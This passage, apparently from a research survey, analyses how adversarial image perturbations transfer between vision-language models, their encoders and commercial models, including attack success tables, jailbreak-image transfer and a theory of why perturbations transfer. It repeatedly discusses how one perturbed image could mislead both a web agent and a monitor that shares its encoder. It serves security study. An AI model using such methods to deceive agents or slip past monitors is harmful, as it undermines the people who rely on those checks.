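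Some monitors might use CLIP directly as a classifier, comparing the whole-image embedding with text labels, rather than as part of a VLM. In a simplified one-layer calculation with nearly uniform attention, Mei and colleagues show that an attack on the embedding changes the n patch vectors by at most about $3/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as it changes the embedding. For 256 patches, this limit is about 0.19.

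They also found that attacking the embedding works poorly against a VLM. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score only to 26, while attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 7. Attacking the patch vectors did, however, disrupt classification, which uses the embedding. On a smaller CLIP encoder, it reduced average classification accuracy across 12 datasets from 59% to 7%. An attack computed to mislead an agent could therefore also disable a simple classifier built on the same encoder.

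### Changing only the encoder

Malik and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, keeping the type of language model fixed and changing the encoder. They built four versions of LLaVA, computed untargeted perturbations through each complete VLM, and tested the resulting images on the other three.

One version had the ordinary CLIP encoder. The other three had robust encoders, trained on perturbed images so that small changes to an image move its embedding less. FARE's developers started with a CLIP encoder and trained it further on perturbed images while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones. The other two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are large encoders of different sizes that share no weights with CLIP. Their developers trained them on perturbed images and captions from the web, with CLIP's text network as a fixed reference, and then on ImageNet.

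The table shows what share of its clean caption score each VLM lost at a budget of 8/255.

| Perturbation computed on | Tried on CLIP | Tried on FARE | Tried on AdvXL-H | Tried on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98% | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| FARE | 65% | 84% | 3% | 5% |
| AdvXL-H | 12% | 18% | 59% | 14% |
| AdvXL-G | 10% | 15% | 14% | 58% |

Malik and colleagues conclude that the encoder largely governs transfer, and that the language model contributes little. The first row supports them. Images that ruined the captions of the CLIP version had almost no effect on the AdvXL versions, although all four started from the same language model. (Each version's language model then went through its own training, so the four were no longer identical.)

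They also describe transfer as high among the CLIP-based encoders, strong between the two AdvXL encoders, and limited between the groups. Their results only partly support this. Perturbations computed on FARE transferred well to CLIP, but those computed on CLIP hardly affected FARE. The AdvXL encoders didn't show much of a family effect either. Perturbations from AdvXL-H reduced AdvXL-G's score by 14% and that of FARE, which is in the CLIP-based group, by 18%. AdvXL-G resists direct attacks better than FARE, but the two losses are about equal when each is measured as a share of the damage from a direct attack.

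Robustness complicates the comparison. An image computed on CLIP may fail on AdvXL-H because AdvXL-H resists all small changes, whatever its relation to CLIP. The results with CLIP as the victim avoid much of this problem, since the victim stays the same and the other three surrogates are all robust. In these results, a common starting point made a large difference. Images computed on FARE, which began as CLIP, reduced CLIP's score by 65%, while images from the two AdvXL encoders reduced it by 12% and 10%. On questions about photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 76% to 44% with images from FARE, but only to 73% and 71% with those from AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G.

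Halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 left the ranking unchanged but weakened every effect. Images from FARE lowered the CLIP version's caption score by 30%, and images from either AdvXL encoder lowered it by 3%, but CLIP's own perturbations were almost as destructive as at the full budget. The attacker needs a larger change to the image when the surrogate is related to the victim's encoder than when it is an exact copy.

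### What further training does to the link

Mei and colleagues found the same one-way pattern between CLIP and FARE with a different attack. Perturbations from FARE lowered the caption score of LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary CLIP by 66%, close to the 65% that Malik and colleagues measured. Perturbations from CLIP lowered the FARE version's score by 2%. TeCoA, another CLIP encoder with further training on perturbed images, was an even better surrogate. Its perturbations lowered the CLIP version's score by 81% and the FARE version's by 75%. OpenFlamingo's results followed the same pattern.

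Mei and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the kinds of changes that mislead each encoder. An attack on ordinary CLIP can rely on faint, fine-grained patterns, but FARE learned to ignore these. To mislead FARE, an attack has to alter the image's apparent content more deeply, which affects CLIP as well. They supported this explanation by tracking the patch vectors during the attacks. Images computed on FARE moved CLIP's vectors far from their original values early on, while images computed on CLIP barely moved FARE's vectors at any stage.

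They call this a paradox for defenders, because a robust encoder protects the VLM that contains it but also gives attackers a better surrogate for attacking other VLMs. Pairing an agent that uses ordinary CLIP with a monitor that uses FARE would give some protection against an attacker who uses only ordinary CLIP, but an attacker who uses FARE could damage both.

Training on perturbed images is a special case, though, because it is meant to change how the encoder responds to them. More often, developers continue to train an encoder so that it works better inside their VLM. Mei and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 and tested their perturbations on two VLMs with encoders trained further in this way, mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, and on MiniGPT-4, which uses an EVA-CLIP encoder. The table shows the share of the caption score that each VLM lost.

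| Perturbation computed on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 43% | 6% | 5% |
| TeCoA | 89% | 27% | 26% |
| FARE | 91% | 33% | 27% |

Attacks that used ordinary CLIP as the surrogate had almost no effect on the two adapted encoders. Attacks that used the robust versions of CLIP had more effect, but much less than on LLaVA-1.5, where half the budget was enough to cause a loss of 66% or more.

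The MiniGPT-4 result is more worrying for anyone relying on a different encoder for protection. MiniGPT-4 uses EVA-CLIP, which has different weights from OpenAI's CLIP but is also a CLIP-type encoder. Perturbations from FARE still removed nearly all of its caption score. Similar training can therefore be enough for transfer when the surrogate is good and the perturbation budget is large.

An experiment on matching images to their captions also suggests that the training recipe matters for transfer. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on a transformer-based CLIP encoder and tested them on ALBEF, another image-text model, and on a convolutional CLIP encoder, an older design that scans the image with small filters. The correct caption lost first place for 17% of images with ALBEF and for 44% with the convolutional CLIP. Two attacks that other researchers had designed for transfer showed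 a similar gap. Some of this gap may reflect how often each model ranks the wrong caption first on clean images.

Replacing the ordinary CLIP surrogate with FARE narrowed the gap, to 35% and 55%. ALBEF, the more distantly related model, gained the most. A good surrogate therefore partly compensates for the target being less closely related to it.

Mei and colleagues also tested the opposite direction by computing perturbations on the adapted encoders. Perturbations computed on mPLUG-Owl2's encoder cut mPLUG-Owl2's caption score from 132 to 9, but Qwen-VL's score fell by only 5%, LLaVA-1.5's by 1%, and OpenFlamingo's not at all. Perturbations computed on Qwen-VL's encoder lowered Qwen-VL's own score by 86% but transferred no better to the other three models. An older attack showed the same pattern, so the poor transfer isn't specific to VEAttack.

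They suggest that large encoders become specialized for their own VLM and its training data. As evidence, they plotted 100 patch vectors from each of three encoders, and each encoder's vectors formed a separate cluster. This is weak support, because two encoders can represent the same information along different axes, and their vectors would then form separate clusters even if the same perturbation misled both. The transfer results are better evidence of specialization, but they don't separate the effect of adaptation from the effects of size or different original weights.

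The most important case for guard models is an encoder that a developer has trained only briefly for a new task. It falls between an exact copy, for which transfer is nearly complete, and an adapted encoder, for which transfer nearly disappears. Neither Mei and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues measure how transfer declines between the two. The results for FARE show that a shared starting point can remain exploitable even after training meant to change the encoder's responses, so it would be unwise to assume that brief ordinary training prevents transfer.

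### Two places where transfer can fail

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that most earlier attacks on encoders assumed a victim with the same or a very similar encoder. For an attack to succeed against other victims, they write, the perturbation must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that change must then alter the answer of the victim's language model. The first condition holds automatically when the encoders are identical, but either can fail when they differ.

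To see why it fails, they compared which patches different models treat as important. They took the top 20% of patches for each of two models and divided the number in both selections by the number in at least one. The result was 0.16 for SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.10 for SigLIP and a smaller CLIP encoder. Two random selections would score about 0.11 on average, since they would share 4% of all patches and cover 36% between them. The encoders therefore agreed hardly more than chance about which parts of an image are important. If an attack concentrates on patches that matter to the surrogate, much of its effect may fall on patches that matter little to the victim.

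The same comparison between LLaVA-1.5 and the large CLIP encoder gave 0.11, which is no better than chance. Yet LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder of this type, and the perturbations that Mei and colleagues computed on CLIP destroyed its captions. Attacks can evidently transfer between models with the same encoder even when different patches are important to each. A strong attack on the shared encoder can corrupt the patch vectors across the whole image, so it matters little which ones the language model relies on. Less of the change carries over to a different encoder, and its location may matter more.

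Zhang and colleagues then looked for a better way to identify the patches a victim relies on. They marked the parts of an image that CLIP needs to match the image to a written description. These parts overlapped more with what LLaVA used, at 0.22, and hiding them removed more key words from a model's captions than hiding the same number of random patches. An earlier attack on encoders, VT-Attack, had reached only 41% of the most relevant patches, and much of its effect fell on the background.

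Their own attack shifts the perturbation toward the marked parts. If M(i, j) is the relevance of the pixel in row i and column j, and the image has R by R pixels, the allowed change at that pixel is

$$\varepsilon(i,j) = r\,\varepsilon + (1-r)\,\varepsilon\,R^2\,\frac{M(i,j)}{\sum_{x,y} M(x,y)}$$

The number r, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the budget is spread evenly. If r is 0.5 and a quarter of the image is equally relevant while the rest is irrelevant, pixels in the relevant quarter may change by 2.5ε and all others by 0.5ε. The average is still ε, but this rule is looser than the usual limit on the largest change, so comparisons with other attacks at nominally the same ε have to account for the difference.

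The attack also disrupts the marked parts more strongly, in both the whole-image embedding and the patches that correspond to nouns in the description. Zhang and colleagues report that it transferred better than earlier encoder attacks to a range of open and commercial VLMs. An attacker can thus recover some of the transfer lost when the encoders differ by targeting content that any VLM must use to describe the image.

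If an agent and its monitor use identical encoders, that is strong evidence that one perturbed image will disturb both. Different encoders are much weaker evidence that it won't, as MiniGPT-4's losses show. Knowing the encoders' names and lineage is also no substitute for testing whether perturbations transfer. The test has to run in both directions, because a developer who computed perturbations only on ordinary CLIP would wrongly conclude that FARE and CLIP fail independently.

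Such a test would also have to compare the errors themselves. The attacks of Malik, Mei and Kim and their colleagues are mostly untargeted, and they are scored by comparing each VLM's answers with correct ones or with its own answers to clean images, so two VLMs can both score poorly on captions even if one describes food and the other a game controller. A monitor that misreads the screen differently from the agent may still detect a problem. In the web shop, the merchant needs the monitor to accept the expensive machine as the cheapest, and a shared encoder makes that easier but doesn't guarantee it.

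## Transfer to commercial models whose encoder is unknown

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main models secret, so outsiders can't look up the encoder as they can for an open VLM. Researchers compute adversarial images on open surrogate models and test them on these commercial models. Most of these tests use targeted attacks, so they are closer to the web shop case than the tests on open models, which are mostly untargeted.

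### How researchers score a reply

To test O-Attack, Nie and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary photographs and picked a random target photograph for each. They perturbed each photograph toward its target, then asked the victim model to caption both the perturbed photograph and the real target. A language model rated how similar the two captions were in meaning, from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

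On the judge's scale, captions with the same subject but a different perspective or missing details get 0.5 to 0.7, and captions that share only a general theme get 0.3 to 0.5. Extra information lowers the rating only slightly, so the attack doesn't have to erase the original picture. When Nie and colleagues perturbed a picture of a motorboat toward a picture of sheep, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described three sheep in a red truck that was carrying a Yamaha boat.

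The rating also doesn't measure whether the victim model's caption mentions anything odd about the image. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 described one perturbed picture as a "distorted, glitched image" of canal boats. The target was a marina, so this caption probably counts as a success for the attacker, although a monitor that produced it would have good reason to raise an alarm. Matching the subject is also a loose standard for an agent in a web shop, where the outcome can depend on a brand name or a price.

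Li and colleagues also tested M-Attack with a stricter measure. They labelled each target picture with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and counted how many appeared in the victim model's caption. On GPT-4o, M-Attack had a 95% success rate by caption similarity, with a threshold of only 0.3, but 54% of the captions contained at least half of the keywords, and 13% contained all of them.

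### From Bard to O-Attack

The 2023 attack on Google's Bard misled it with 22% of the images, and Bard rejected 5%. Two years later, Li and colleagues tried the same attack on GPT-4o, and it succeeded 9% of the time under their own criterion. Of the attacks they compared, their M-Attack, which uses random crops, was the first to succeed on most images.

M-Attack's successors keep the crops and the CLIP surrogates. FOA-Attack, also from 2025, matches local features as well as whole-image embeddings. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the gradients of two M-Attack crops can be almost at right angles even when the crops overlap heavily, so successive steps pull the image in unrelated directions. Their M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of several crops at each step. (They are a different group from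 the Zhao and colleagues who attacked CLIP and BLIP in 2023.) MPCAttack, also from 2026, adds two other kinds of surrogate to the CLIP ensemble: DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and a small open VLM.

Nie and colleagues ran these attacks and their own O-Attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They also ran AnyAttack, which uses a network trained to generate perturbations. The table shows success rates on ten models they call frontier commercial models.

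| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5.4 | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| M-Attack | 36.2% | 29.1% | 42.8% | 38.2% |
| FOA-Attack | 44.0% | 35.0% | 50.2% | 48.3% |
| MPCAttack | 64.6% | 43.5% | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 65.5% | 46.5% | 76.4% | 66.7% |
| O-Attack | 77.1% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% |

M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack use the same three CLIP surrogates, all of which were already public in 2025. The rise from 36.2% to 77.1% therefore comes from better ways of computing the perturbation. O-Attack beats the best earlier attack by 31 points on GPT-5.4, but by only 5 on Claude 4.6 and 3 on Gemini 3.1.

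"Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and "Gemini 3.1" is Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. At least four of the ten models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, so their encoders aren't hidden. O-Attack averaged 81% on the four closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Nie and colleagues also tested 14 other widely used models, for a total of 24, and O-Attack averaged 81.7% on these. Its success rate ranged from 49.2% on Seed 2.0 Lite to 95.5% on LLaVA v1.6. On Seed, M-Attack reached only 12.6% and MPCAttack 23.4%. It is unclear what makes Seed harder to attack.

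The attack also takes little compute. Generating one image took about four minutes on a single gaming graphics card. With one CLIP surrogate instead of three, O-Attack still averaged at least 60% on six of the frontier models.

In all of these tests, the attacker controlled the whole picture. A merchant controls only a product photo, which fills part of a screenshot and which the browser may resize, so the percentages don't apply directly to the web shop.

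### How visible the changes are

A budget of 16/255 lets each colour value change by up to 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of its range. O-Attack changes values by about 9 steps on average.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people notice such changes by showing participants 50 images, half of them perturbed with M-Attack-V2, and asking which ones were perturbed. At 16/255, participants identified 42% of the perturbed images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they identified 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. M-Attack-V2 changes pixels by about as much as O-Attack on average, so people would probably notice O-Attack's changes at similar rates.

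A detection rate of 42% with a false alarm rate of only 2% means that many of the perturbations are visible to people who are looking for them, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that they are hard to detect. Shoppers and users of web agents are not looking for them, and often no person looks at the image at all.

Attacks with the same budget can differ in how visible their changes are. In a second study, participants saw 40 images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of AnyAttack's images and 32% of M-Attack-V2's. Since all 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to select half, these figures only rank the attacks by visibility.

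Nie and colleagues tested smaller perturbation budgets on six of the frontier models. O-Attack's average success rate was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. M-Attack lost a larger share of its success, falling from 39.7% at the largest budget to 12.2% at the smallest. Over the same range, O-Attack's rate fell from 80% to 25% on Kimi K2.5, but only from 83% to 59% on Qwen 3.5. At the two smaller budgets, every per-model rate is a whole percentage, which suggests that Nie and colleagues used 100 image pairs there instead of 1,000, so these rates are less precise.

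### Specific questions and longer reasoning

Monitoring is more likely to involve a specific question about the screen than a request for a caption. Nie and colleagues tested question answering by perturbing 300 photographs from a standard visual question-answering dataset. Their score gives partial credit for an answer that only some human annotators gave. The six models averaged 60.7% on the clean photographs and 16.1% on O-Attack's versions, although the attack doesn't use the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 45.2% to 7.4%.

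In the captioning test, M-Attack got these six models to report the target in only about 40% of cases, but it lowered their accuracy on the same questions to 29.3%, less than half of the clean score. The two tests used different photographs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many perturbed images cause wrong answers without making the model report the target. A low success rate for a targeted attack is therefore weak evidence that a monitor would still interpret the image correctly.

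Nie and colleagues tried five levels of reasoning effort on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found no consistent benefit, even though longer reasoning might give a model more chance to notice inconsistencies. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high effort. That difference could be noise, but it gives no sign that reasoning protects the model. In one case, GPT-5.5 resisted the image when it answered directly but described the target when it reasoned at length.

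Earlier models showed the same pattern. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images with GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because models reason in text, while their reasoning and non-reasoning versions share similar vision components, so extra reasoning doesn't correct a wrong description of the image.

OpenAI's o3 was a harder test of this explanation because it could also zoom in on parts of an image, but M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images. In one example, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still resembled the target.

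### Why older attacks score lower on newer models

M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4o when Li and colleagues introduced it, and 29% on GPT-5.4 when Nie and colleagues tried it a year later. This drop may not mean that commercial models have become much more robust. The table compares M-Attack's results at 16/255 across three papers.

| Victim | Tested by | Similarity threshold | Image pairs | M-Attack's success |
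|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues | 0.5 | 1,000 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,000 | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues | 0.5 | 1,000 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 85% |
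| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Nie and colleagues | 0.5 | 1,000 | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhao and colleagues | 0.3 | 100 | 88% |

Part of the difference comes from the test. With a threshold of 0.3, a caption that shares only a general theme with the target can count as a success. Such choices can greatly change the measured success rate. For AnyAttack, Zhao and colleagues measured 28% on GPT-6 Astra at 0.3, whereas Nie and colleagues measured 2.3% on the older GPT-5.4 at 0.5. On xAI's models, Zhao's group measured 49% on Grok 4.7, and Nie's group measured 1.5% on an earlier Grok. Both companies' newer models are unlikely to have become that much easier to attack. The different thresholds probably don't explain the whole gap, since the two groups also used different target photographs.

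Small samples add uncertainty. If an attack's true success rate is p, the rate measured on n random pairs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 40%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.5 points with 1,000. A measured rate will usually fall within two standard errors of the true one, or about 10 points with 100 pairs and 3 points with 1,000. M-Attack's rate on GPT-6 Astra fell from 40% to 28% when Zhao and colleagues moved from 100 pairs to 1,000. M-Attack-V2 scored 58%, 72% and 76% on GPT-6 Luna in different experiments that all used 100 pairs and the same budget.

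Attack developers also make choices that suit the models available to them. Zhao and colleagues chose M-Attack-V2's surrogates based on how well attacks built with them transferred to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. Later models are a fairer test because they weren't used to design the attack.

These factors don't explain everything. With the same threshold and number of pairs, M-Attack's success fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, although the judge also changed. The drop came after GPT-5, on which M-Attack reached 98%. Success rose on the other two companies' models, from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. So there is no general trend toward more robust commercial models.

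Even at OpenAI, newer models may be harder to steer without being harder to confuse. Zhang and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, using three CLIP surrogates and another model to judge success. Their own attack succeeded on 80% of images with GPT-4o and 82% with GPT-5.4, with an average budget of only 8/255. Of the other three attacks, two did better on GPT-5.4 and the third did at most a point worse. One of the two that did better was the 2023 attack on Bard, which they had adapted to the three surrogates and which scored 46% on GPT-4o and 53% on GPT-5.4.

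### Results on later models

Nie and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Zhao and colleagues have since tried M-Attack-V2 on later models. The table shows its success rates at 16/255 with a threshold of 0.3. For the last column, they added DINOv2 and a small VLM, the same two surrogates that MPCAttack uses.

| Victim | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 100 pairs, two more surrogates |
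|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 52% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 61% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | not tested | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 88% | 99% |

Success rates were lower on the stricter measure, which requires a caption to contain all of the target's keywords, at 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models differ more at smaller perturbation budgets. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT-6 models, 69% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% with Grok 4.7. At 4/255, it succeeded on at most 20% with the GPT-6 models, but 57% with Grok 4.7.

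*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports tests of its attack, IAU-FOA, on five other recent models: three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The attack averaged 66.7% over 1,000 pairs per model, 21.5 points more than MPCAttack. The largest gain was on GPT-5.6 Luna, from 25.0% to 55.7%. The gains over the best earlier attack were only 7 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10 points on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

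O-Attack's gains followed a similar pattern. Older attacks already worked well on Claude and Gemini, so the newer ones mostly narrowed the gap between those models and OpenAI's. A low attack success rate one year has been a poor predictor of how well a model will resist the next year's attacks, even when the model doesn't change.

### What transfer reveals about a hidden encoder

If an image computed on CLIP makes Claude report sheep, that doesn't show that Claude contains CLIP or something derived from it, because attacks can succeed at fairly similar rates on related and unrelated encoders. Zhang and colleagues' attack on a single CLIP surrogate succeeded on 55% of captions from LLaVA, which contains a CLIP encoder, and on 39% of captions from Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained its encoder from scratch.

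While choosing surrogates for M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on pairs of encoders and tested them on three commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

| Surrogate pair | Patch size | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 pixels | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 pixels | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 pixels | 96% | 16% | 91% |
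| Two CLIP encoders | 32 pixels | 79% | 70% | 59% |

DINOv2 learned without captions, so its training differs from CLIP's more than SigLIP's does. Yet DINOv2 and CLIP with the same patch size gave nearly the same results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and fairly close results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If successful transfer showed that a target contains the surrogate's encoder, GPT-4o would have to contain both CLIP and DINOv2. Changing CLIP's patch size from 14 to 32 pixels made a much bigger difference. In this experiment, success depended more on the surrogates' patch size than on how they were trained.

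Claude 3.7 resisted three of the four pairs but was vulnerable to the fourth, which worked least well on the other two models. Its vision system must therefore have differed from theirs in some way that affects transfer. It may have used larger patches or resized images differently before they reached the encoder, but the success rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

Adding DINOv2 and a small VLM to M-Attack-V2's surrogates raised its success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. The gain could mean that these models respond to features CLIP doesn't capture well, or it could be the usual benefit of a larger and more varied ensemble.

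Failed attacks are just as ambiguous about which encoder a model uses. A perturbation may fail because the target model has an unrelated encoder, because its developer trained the encoder to resist small changes, or because the company compresses images before the model receives them. Some recent models may not have a separate encoder like LLaVA's CLIP encoder, if their developers trained them on images and text together from the start.

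Successful transfer shows only that the victim responds to some of the same image features as the surrogates, strongly enough to change its answer. The result applies to one version of a model, and a company can replace the vision system without changing the product's name. M-Attack's success rate rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is a reason to repeat such tests whenever the agent or the monitor gets a new version.

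## Why some perturbations transfer and others do not

An image computed on CLIP can make Claude or Gemini describe something that isn't there. But the largest study of image jailbreaks found almost no transfer between open VLMs, even when they shared a vision encoder. Both results are well supported, so the difference must come from the image's intended effect on the model, how the attacker computes the image, or how researchers score the outcome.

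### Jailbreak images that work on one model

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open VLMs. Most belong to Prismatic, a suite that combines a few vision encoders and language models in many ways under a common training procedure. The team built 18 more with the same code. Many pairs of these VLMs share an encoder or a language model, so the tests can show whether a shared component helps an image transfer.

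To compute an image x, they minimized

$$L(x) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

where $q_n$ is a harmful request, $r_n$ is a reply that complies with it, and $p_m$ is the probability that VLM m gives this reply when it receives the image and the request. A single image has to work for all the requests. It doesn't have to resemble a photograph, and each pixel can take any value. Starting from random noise or from a photograph made no difference. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and helpful the replies were, on a scale that runs from 0% to 100% after conversion.

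Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the VLM it was computed on within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. None transferred to another VLM, even one with the same encoder or language model. They then attacked three ensembles of eight VLMs each. Each image worked on all eight VLMs in its ensemble and on none outside it. Attacking eight VLMs took about as many steps as attacking one, so the extra models evidently did little to narrow down the images that would work.

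Niu and colleagues earlier reported image jailbreaks that did transfer, and Schaeffer's group suspects that scoring explains much of the disagreement. Niu's group counted any reply as a success unless it began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense could count. They also gave no success rate for ordinary images. When Schaeffer's group gave LLaVA one of the published example prompts without any image, LLaVA wrote almost the same harmful reply.

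### Exceptions among near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues found some transfer between VLMs that started out identical, with the same CLIP encoder, the same language model and the same random initial weights in the projector. A jailbreak image scored about 87.5% on the VLM under attack. It raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on VLMs whose training had included one or two more datasets. Further training on the same data gradually weakened transfer. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40% with the image, not far above the 30% without it.

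One small difference in training prevented transfer. Some developers, including LLaVA's, train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train the two together from the start. An image computed on a VLM trained in one stage had no effect on its two-stage counterpart. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to giving the projector different initial weights, and they take the result as a strong sign that the link between encoder and language model is critical for transfer.

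Images optimized against an ensemble of eight near-identical surrogate VLMs scored close to the maximum on a similar VLM left out of the ensemble, except when that VLM was the two-stage model. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer, but only between models that are much more alike than they need to be for attacks on image content to transfer. For example, a content perturbation made on FARE removed nearly all of MiniGPT-4's caption score, although the two models have different encoder weights.

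The constraints that an attack adds probably affect transfer more than the number of possible images does. M-Attack, for example, has to match a target picture in many random crops and on several encoders at once. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may fail to transfer because images offer too much freedom. A text jailbreak of 20 tokens is one of roughly $10^{100}$ possible strings, whereas an image of 512 by 512 pixels is one of about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$, so an attack can easily find one that works only on the surrogate. This can't be the only reason, because a 224-by-224 image with a perturbation budget of 16/255 still has around $10^{228{,}000}$ possible versions, and perturbations of this kind do transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports much better transfer for image jailbreaks and attributes the earlier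 failures to overfitting.

### One function, two representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that changes to a model's input can transfer to another model, while changes to its representation (the vectors inside it) generally don't unless the two models arrange their vectors in the same way.

Their derivation starts with a network that turns an input x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output as a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network uses different vectors and different weights:

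$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{T} w$$

where Q is an invertible matrix. The two differences cancel, because $\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x) = w^T Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. Both networks therefore give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs change by the same amount, and transfer is perfect.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector d directly to the representation. The first output changes by $w \cdot d$ and the second by $\tilde w \cdot d = w \cdot (Qd)$. These are equal for every d only if $w^T Q = w^T$, which an arbitrary Q won't satisfy.

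For example, let w be (1, 0) and φ(x) be (3, 1), so the first network's output is 3. If Q is a clockwise quarter turn, the second network represents the same input as (1, −3) and has weights (0, −1), so its output is also 3. Adding d = (1, 0) to both representations raises the first output to 4, but the second network's vector becomes (2, −3) and its output stays at 3. But an input change that moves the first network's vector to (4, 1) moves the second's to (1, −4), and both outputs become 4.

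For a limited length of d, the attacker gets the largest effect on the first network by pointing d in the direction of w. If Q is a rotation, the share of that effect which carries over is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation turns w in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. R is zero on average, and its expected size is about

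$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For H = 1,024, this is 0.025, so the effect on the second network is typically 2.5% of the effect on the first, and half the time it has the wrong sign. Gupta and colleagues also show that the probability of |R| reaching t is at most $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$. At the same H, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is therefore at most 1.2%.

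They tested the distinction on ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random initial weights. Pixel changes computed on some of the classifiers worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes added to an inner layer worked on the attacked classifiers but hardly at all on the others, except that changes to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks differ little at that depth.

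Gupta and colleagues attacked language models by placing 80 computed vectors, which don't correspond to any words, in front of a harmful request. Vectors that jailbroke one model mostly had no effect on independently developed models, even though those models accepted vectors of the same length. The vectors did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in fine-tuning. Two models' representations of the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

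### Where an image perturbation fits

An image perturbation changes the encoder's input, but it reaches the language model as a change in the image's representation. Gupta and colleagues regard text as the real input of a VLM and an image as closer to a disturbance of the model's internal vectors. On this view, text jailbreaks should transfer between VLMs and image jailbreaks should not. They computed text jailbreaks on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and there was some sign that the jailbreaks transferred better to VLMs with the same kind of language model as the VLMs used to compute them. The VLMs received no images, so this was close to a test of language models alone.

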